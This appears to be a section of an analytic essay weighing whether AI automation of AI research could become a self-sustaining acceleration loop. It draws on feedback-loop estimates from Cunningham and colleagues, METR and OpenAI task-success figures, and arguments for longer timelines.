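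Research effort seems to have grown very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI for its own staff grew 100-fold in six months. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI researchers' median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September 2026 to $2,400 in October. The share of compute can't keep growing this fast, because it can't exceed 100%. Once it stops growing, AI can supply more research only if it gets more compute or becomes more efficient or more capable.

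The harder question is whether the loop could sustain itself without growth in compute and staff. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong it would have to be, using an index of capability from Epoch AI. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

- Returns to research, which they set at 1.
- The response of capability to software efficiency, which they put at 6.5 from the link between compute and scores on the index.
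- The rise in research productivity for each additional point on the index, which is the least certain of the three.

Productivity therefore has to rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises productivity by no more than about 9%. Models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is what 16 successive gains of 9% would produce. Gains of 15% would have made them more than nine times as productive. Workers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be below 9%.

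On these numbers, the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. But the calculation averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may contribute more per point than the average. It also assumes that a gain in algorithms raises capability as much as the same gain in compute, which is wrong if many algorithms depend on scale.

METR's finding at Anthropic doesn't contradict this. AI that makes research twice as fast can raise the pace of progress without making it keep accelerating. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is more alarmed, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that simply extending the trend puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

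Part of the broader acceleration may have other causes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers it more likely that companies brought future gains forward by training larger models. Anthropic's Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times larger. A company can't repeat a jump of that size every few months. But METR found that the faster pace at Anthropic has lasted a year, and larger models are a less convincing explanation for that.

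### The case for a longer wait

Some researchers expect full automation to take much longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040. Erdil had earlier helped estimate r for computer chess at about 0.8, one of the lowest estimates. But Erdil still saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

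Results on real work give some support to forecasts of a longer wait. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks AI can complete inside companies are much shorter than METR's tests suggest, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tests, the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours.

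Real tasks are messier and harder to check, so the lower success rates are probably a better guide to how much research AI can do alone. But those rates are rising quickly. In March 2026, they were 23% and 13%. If the rate for the longer tasks kept rising by 22 percentage points every seven months, it would pass 50% in about five months.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for running models. If AI speeds up only some parts of research, the others become bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the software and progress then slows until AI can improve the others. Some parts, such as how fully a program uses a chip, also have limited room for improvement.

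Progress could also accelerate in some fields and not in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures began to improve faster around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but most of these measures cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues think that self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in such fields. AI could then improve algorithms faster and faster while its ability to do most other jobs improved at a much more ordinary pace, because the data for those jobs would still come from slow, messy work in the real world.
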